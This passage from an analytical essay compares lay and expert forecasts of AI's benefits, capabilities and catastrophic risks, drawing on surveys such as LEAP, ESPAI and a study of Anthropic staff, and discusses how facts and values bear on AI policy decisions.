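Whether the public underestimated or overestimated the risk also depends on which of the tournament's experts are used as the standard. The public's original estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 was slightly below the specialists' figure but about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side. AI as Normal Technology's *AI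 existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such estimates altogether as a guide for governments, and if that is right, there is no reliable expert figure to judge the public's answer against.

### Dread and death tolls

Even where experts have good figures, lay people may mean something different by "risk". The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that experts judge a hazard mainly by how many people it is expected to kill each year. Lay people also consider whether those exposed chose the risk and can control it, whether it could kill many people at once, who bears the harm, and how well science understands it. In one study he described, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic accepted that lay people sometimes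 lack information, but he thought their idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts leave out.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected papers. He agreed that people can reasonably care about more than the number of deaths but thought ordinary mistakes explained much of the disagreement. People judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, pay less attention to its probability when frightened, pick up fears from one another, and overlook the risks of the alternatives. Sunstein wanted governments to respect the public's considered values and leave questions of fact to experts.

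AI has most of the features on Slovic's list. Few people chose to be exposed to it, its harms could be worldwide, and its own developers don't fully understand it. A member of the public could therefore accept a researcher's estimate of 5% and be far more worried by it than the researcher is, without either being wrong. But Slovic's argument doesn't support the public's forecast of 2026, because dread has no bearing on whether that date is correct. Sunstein has the better case there. Slovic also co-wrote research on chemical risks that Caplan cites as convincing evidence of public bias.

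Americans themselves might accept a division like Sunstein's. In a poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), respondents thought science should get 57% of the focus in public policy debates and the public's values 42%.

### Against alarm and against calm

Writers can use the case for discounting lay opinion against public alarm or public calm, depending on which experts they choose. Jobs are the natural subject for arguing against alarm. Caplan's list of the public's four main economic errors, published in Reason, includes "make-work bias", the tendency to see labour-saving changes as a loss, and "pessimistic bias". The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the American public expect AI to have a positive effect on people's jobs. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* warns that readers might take such figures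 as "evidence of public ignorance".

A Cato Institute post about the 2026 state legislative sessions describes US legislators as fixated on regulating AI, "perhaps believing that AI is to blame for the economic woes" on voters' minds.

However, Caplan compared the public with economists on economic questions, and the 73% are experts on AI. People can know how to train a model without knowing how quickly a laid-off truck driver will find other work. The public's answers on AI are also sensitive to framing. According to Second Raven, net opinion reverses sharply when people think about society instead of themselves.

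Zhang and Dafoe give an example of the argument that the public worries too little about AI. Their respondents ranked AI low among the risks of the next ten years, while some experts on catastrophic risk thought unsafe AI could be a significant danger. They called this gap "a fruitful area for efforts to educate the public". But the World Economic Forum's experts had also ranked harm from AI low, so judged against them, the public needed no correcting. Zhang and Dafoe also suggest a more charitable explanation, that people expected the danger to come later than ten years.

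*ai risk and the rational voter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies rational irrationality to people who dismiss AI risk. One person's correct opinion about AI almost never changes the outcome, so most people will believe whatever is comfortable or ignore the subject. The post extends this argument to AI companies' staff. An employee whose work raises the chance of extinction by 0.001% may round that to zero because of the job's rewards, even though it equals 80,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If incentives can bias the beliefs of the people who know most about AI, Caplan's adjustments for bias matter at least as much for AI experts as they did for economists.

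Another interview for 80,000 Hours introduces Caplan as "pretty sceptical" that AI will bring extreme, rapid change or has a meaningful chance of going terribly. By his own test, he is a layman on how capable AI will become and should presume that the researchers are right, though the same test makes them laymen on how AI will affect the economy.

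## What the disagreement turns on

Since economists and AI researchers are experts on different parts of the subject, a government that wants to defer to experts has to decide which ones. A government that wants to follow the public has a similar problem, because different samples of the public give very different answers.

### Who counts as the public and as an expert

In 2024, Pew asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years, and 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public said it would be positive. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about the same thing in April and May 2026 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that began in June 2025. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports positive answers from 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The gap shrank from 39 points to about 15, almost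 entirely because the public's figure rose.

Americans probably did not warm to AI in between, since Pew's question about concern and excitement shows opinion becoming more negative since 2021. But the samples differ a great deal. Pew recruits its public panel at random, while most of LEAP's 1,400 or so members of the public had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. FRI reweights them to match the US population, but that can't correct for having too many people who enjoy long questionnaires. Some of them had also been making forecasts about AI for nine months by then, which may have changed their views.

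Wording could explain part of the difference. Both percentages combine "somewhat" and "very" positive answers, but they also depend on the other options offered. Lay respondents choose "don't know" far more often than researchers do, so a question that made it harder to avoid taking a side could raise the public's positive share while barely changing the experts'. Someone could measure this by asking both panels Pew's exact question in the same month. Until then, 17% is the better guide to what Americans in general think, and 42% mostly reflects the views of people who like taking part in research.

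LEAP's experts are also a different group from ESPAI's. Grace's team invites everyone who has published at certain venues, whereas FRI picks people it regards as leaders in their fields. At its launch, the LEAP panel had 76 computer scientists, who made up less than a quarter of it, along with 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, some of them at GovAI.

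This mixture seems to have mattered less than one might expect. FRI compared pairs of expert groups on questions from LEAP's first three waves where an answer implied faster or slower progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Tests on groups this small can miss moderate differences, but they would probably have detected it if economists had been consistently much more sceptical than everyone else.

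LEAP's experts seem more cautious than ESPAI's researchers about when very capable AI will arrive, even though LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work. ESPAI's researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FRI defined as a system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. However, that date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. For someone with exactly those views, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the date comparable to ESPAI's 2047 lies between those years.

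The choice of experts matters much more when they all work for one leading AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The second gap isn't entirely a disagreement, since each person was judging their own job, and AI might be able to do most of a programmer's work long before it can do most of a roofer's.

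The two samples were also treated differently. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that the 10,980 adults came from a weighted opt-in panel, while 1,334 staff from every department answered an unweighted internal poll. Adults could choose "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher's team left those answers out. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. These differences don't come close to explaining the 52-point gap.

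Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, which helps them judge what AI can do. They also have a financial interest in people believing that it can do a lot. Duncan Weldon, in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), notes that cynics can see why AI companies would talk up their technology before selling shares to the public. But Sacher and colleagues found that, among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups seem to differ mainly about what AI will be able to do, which evidence can eventually settle.

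Economists may be answering a different question. In September 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of finance experts about AI risk, meaning the danger to the wider economy from so much investment in one industry. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) quotes John Cochrane of Stanford, who disagreed that this danger existed because the worst threats, such as war, hit many industries at once. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed that it did, pointing to the debt that large technology companies had taken on. Neither answer can be compared with ESPAI's 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

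### Who forecasts better

ESPAI's own results give some reason to doubt the experts' forecasts. Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, which were only a year apart. The 2023 survey covered more venues, so some of the change may come from who took part. Researchers had also seen ChatGPT by then, and it is sensible to change a forecast in response to new evidence. But if one year's news could move the forecast that far, the earlier forecasts deserved much less confidence than a single date suggests.

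The public's position relative to the experts has reversed. In 2018 the public expected HLMI decades earlier than researchers did, but in LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, the public's median implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, and the public expected 12%. Part of the reversal may come from the questions, since a share of rideshare trips is easier to picture than a machine that can do nearly everything. LEAP's public respondents were also unusual, which may explain some of it. Whatever its cause, the reversal makes it harder to apply Caplan's argument to AI timelines, because Caplan describes a public that errs consistently in one direction.

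The two groups were further apart on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might typically take a PhD student several days each. In 2025, 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of its public expected AI to solve nearly all the problems by the end of 2030. If it does, the experts will have been nearly four times as likely as the public to be right, but more than three-quarters of them will have been wrong. A government that followed the majority of either group would then have made the same mistake.

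Superforecasters were much closer to the experts. In the same three waves, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, implied less progress in 26% and more in 4%. If AI improves faster than the experts expected, the superforecasters' forecasts will have been further off than the experts' on most of the questions where the two groups differed. That would weaken the case for preferring superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk to the specialists' higher ones, though someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it is.

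One of LEAP's later questions already has an early result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long those tasks would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts'.

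The METR result slightly favours the experts over the public on the pace of progress, but it is a single result from a period of very rapid progress. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on it, whether that expectation came from knowledge or enthusiasm. The public's 2018 forecast for HLMI could still prove more accurate than the researchers' 2016 forecast, since any arrival before the middle of 2043 would be closer to the public's date of 2026 than to the researchers' date of 2061, although the public was judging an easier milestone.

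A fairer test needs questions that enthusiasts can get wrong, such as how quickly businesses adopt AI or how many people lose their jobs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys on AI's adoption and effects as well as its capabilities, which FRI plans to continue through 2028. Some of the panel's questions will still be poor tests. For example, FRI asked panellists whether most of the panel would one day agree that AGI exists, so the people making the forecast also decide whether it came true.

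### Why a gloomier public expects fewer disasters

Forecasts of harm are harder to score, because serious harms are rarer than benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a LEAP wave from May and June 2026, in which respondents estimated how likely AI was, by the end of 2050, to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

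It will take a long time to find out who is right. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2035, which makes their overall forecast for 2035 about 31%. If the public spread its 35% over the years in the same way, its figure would be 17.5%. The chance of no event by 2035 would then be 69% according to the experts and 82.5% according to the public, so that outcome would be only slight evidence for the public. An event by 2035 would be somewhat stronger evidence for the experts, with a ratio of 31 to 17.5, but still far from proof.

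The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, but the published highlights of the wave include no figure for the public to compare with these. In an earlier American survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was only about 1%.

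Rethink Priorities' public estimate of 15% for extinction is hard to reconcile with the LEAP public's 35% for an event that might kill 50 people. The first is more than two-fifths of the second, whereas LEAP's experts put the chance of the vast catastrophe by 2050 at about a thirtieth of the chance of the smaller event. The two surveys had different respondents and deadlines 50 years apart, but it seems unlikely that many people believe AI disasters would so often end in extinction. More likely, people struggle to express very small probabilities as percentages, as FRI's earlier experiment with odds suggested. That problem matters much less for the 35% estimate, which is far from zero.

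If the 35% is roughly what LEAP's public believes, the public is less positive about AI than the experts but also thinks a serious accident is less likely. These views are consistent because much of what the public dislikes about AI would not count as a disaster. In a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common fears were job loss (64%) and cognitive dependency, or relying on AI to think (56%). In LEAP's spring survey, two-thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Someone who is sure that people will lose jobs and friendships because of AI has good reason to be negative about it, even if they think it will never kill anyone.

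The public also expects AI to be less powerful than experts do. Its median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says most people find AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search", while many of the people building it fear it could destroy humanity. Less capable AI is less likely to do serious damage, such as crashing a power grid, and LEAP's experts reason in the same way. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

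An expert can think a deadly AI accident is likely and still expect AI to benefit the country, because powerful AI could also do more good. An accident that killed 50 people would be terrible, but a new treatment for a common cancer could save that many lives in a day.

This explanation doesn't fit everyone. In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, Pew's Eileen Yam described public fears that AI was fundamentally uncontrollable, as well as harmful to human abilities. People who fear that AI is uncontrollable are worried about something close to what the experts forecast. To find out how common this fear is, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents how they feel about AI, how capable they expect it to become and how likely they think a disaster is.

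### Which part of a decision is factual

Even with a perfect forecast of the chance of harm, a government deciding whether to allow a company's project would still have to weigh the size of the harm against the size of the benefit. Suppose the project has a probability *p* of causing a harm of size *H*, and otherwise produces a benefit of size *B*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*, which is negative when *H*/*B* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With a 5% chance of harm, the expected value is negative if the harm is more than 19 times as large as the benefit (0.95/0.05). With a 10% chance, the threshold is 9 times.

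Experts can help establish whether the probability is 5% or 10%, and they can estimate how many people the project might hurt or help. But knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone decide how many lost jobs a medical advance is worth, or how much worse a harm is when it falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Those judgments set the ratio of harm to benefit, and a researcher has no more authority over them than a truck driver does.

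Experts often give both parts of the answer at once. Asked whether investment in AI endangered the economy, Steve Kaplan, a finance professor at Chicago Booth, told the Chicago Booth Review "probably yes", but said the expected benefits were so high that the trade-off was extremely favourable. The first half of his answer is a professional judgment, while the second also depends on whether gains to investors can make up for the harm to people who would lose their jobs in a crash.

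A survey could separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values by asking people for their estimate of a risk and the highest risk they would accept. If the public and experts gave similar estimates but the public accepted less risk, the dispute would be about values. If both groups accepted the same risk but gave different estimates, better evidence could in principle resolve the dispute.

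Facts and values are harder to separate when experts disagree widely. In FRI's 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Under the formula above, stopping is justified at 3% only if the harm is more than about 32 times the benefit, and at 0.38% only if it is more than about 262 times. Someone who thinks the harm is 20 times the benefit would go ahead on either estimate, and someone who thinks it is 1,000 times would stop on either. But at 100 times, the decision depends on which group the government believes. An official can then get the answer they prefer by choosing the experts, without having to defend a view about values.

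Experts also make a value judgment when they choose which harms to count. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the Delphi study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe only a 0.3% chance by the same year. Much of the difference must come from the definitions. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or other harms, while in LEAP it meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

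LEAP's smaller harm event pairs the same $100 billion with 50 deaths instead of a million. Taken literally, the smaller event's threshold equates a death with $2 billion and the other with $100,000. The researchers surely didn't mean to put a price on life, but someone had to decide which losses were bad enough to count, and that decision requires more than AI expertise.

Experts also cannot always estimate the risk separately from the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of LEAP's forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A low estimate of catastrophe may therefore already assume that governments will act. If a government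 does nothing because the estimate is low, it removes one of the reasons the estimate was low. Whether governments act depends partly on what voters demand, which AI researchers have no special ability to predict.
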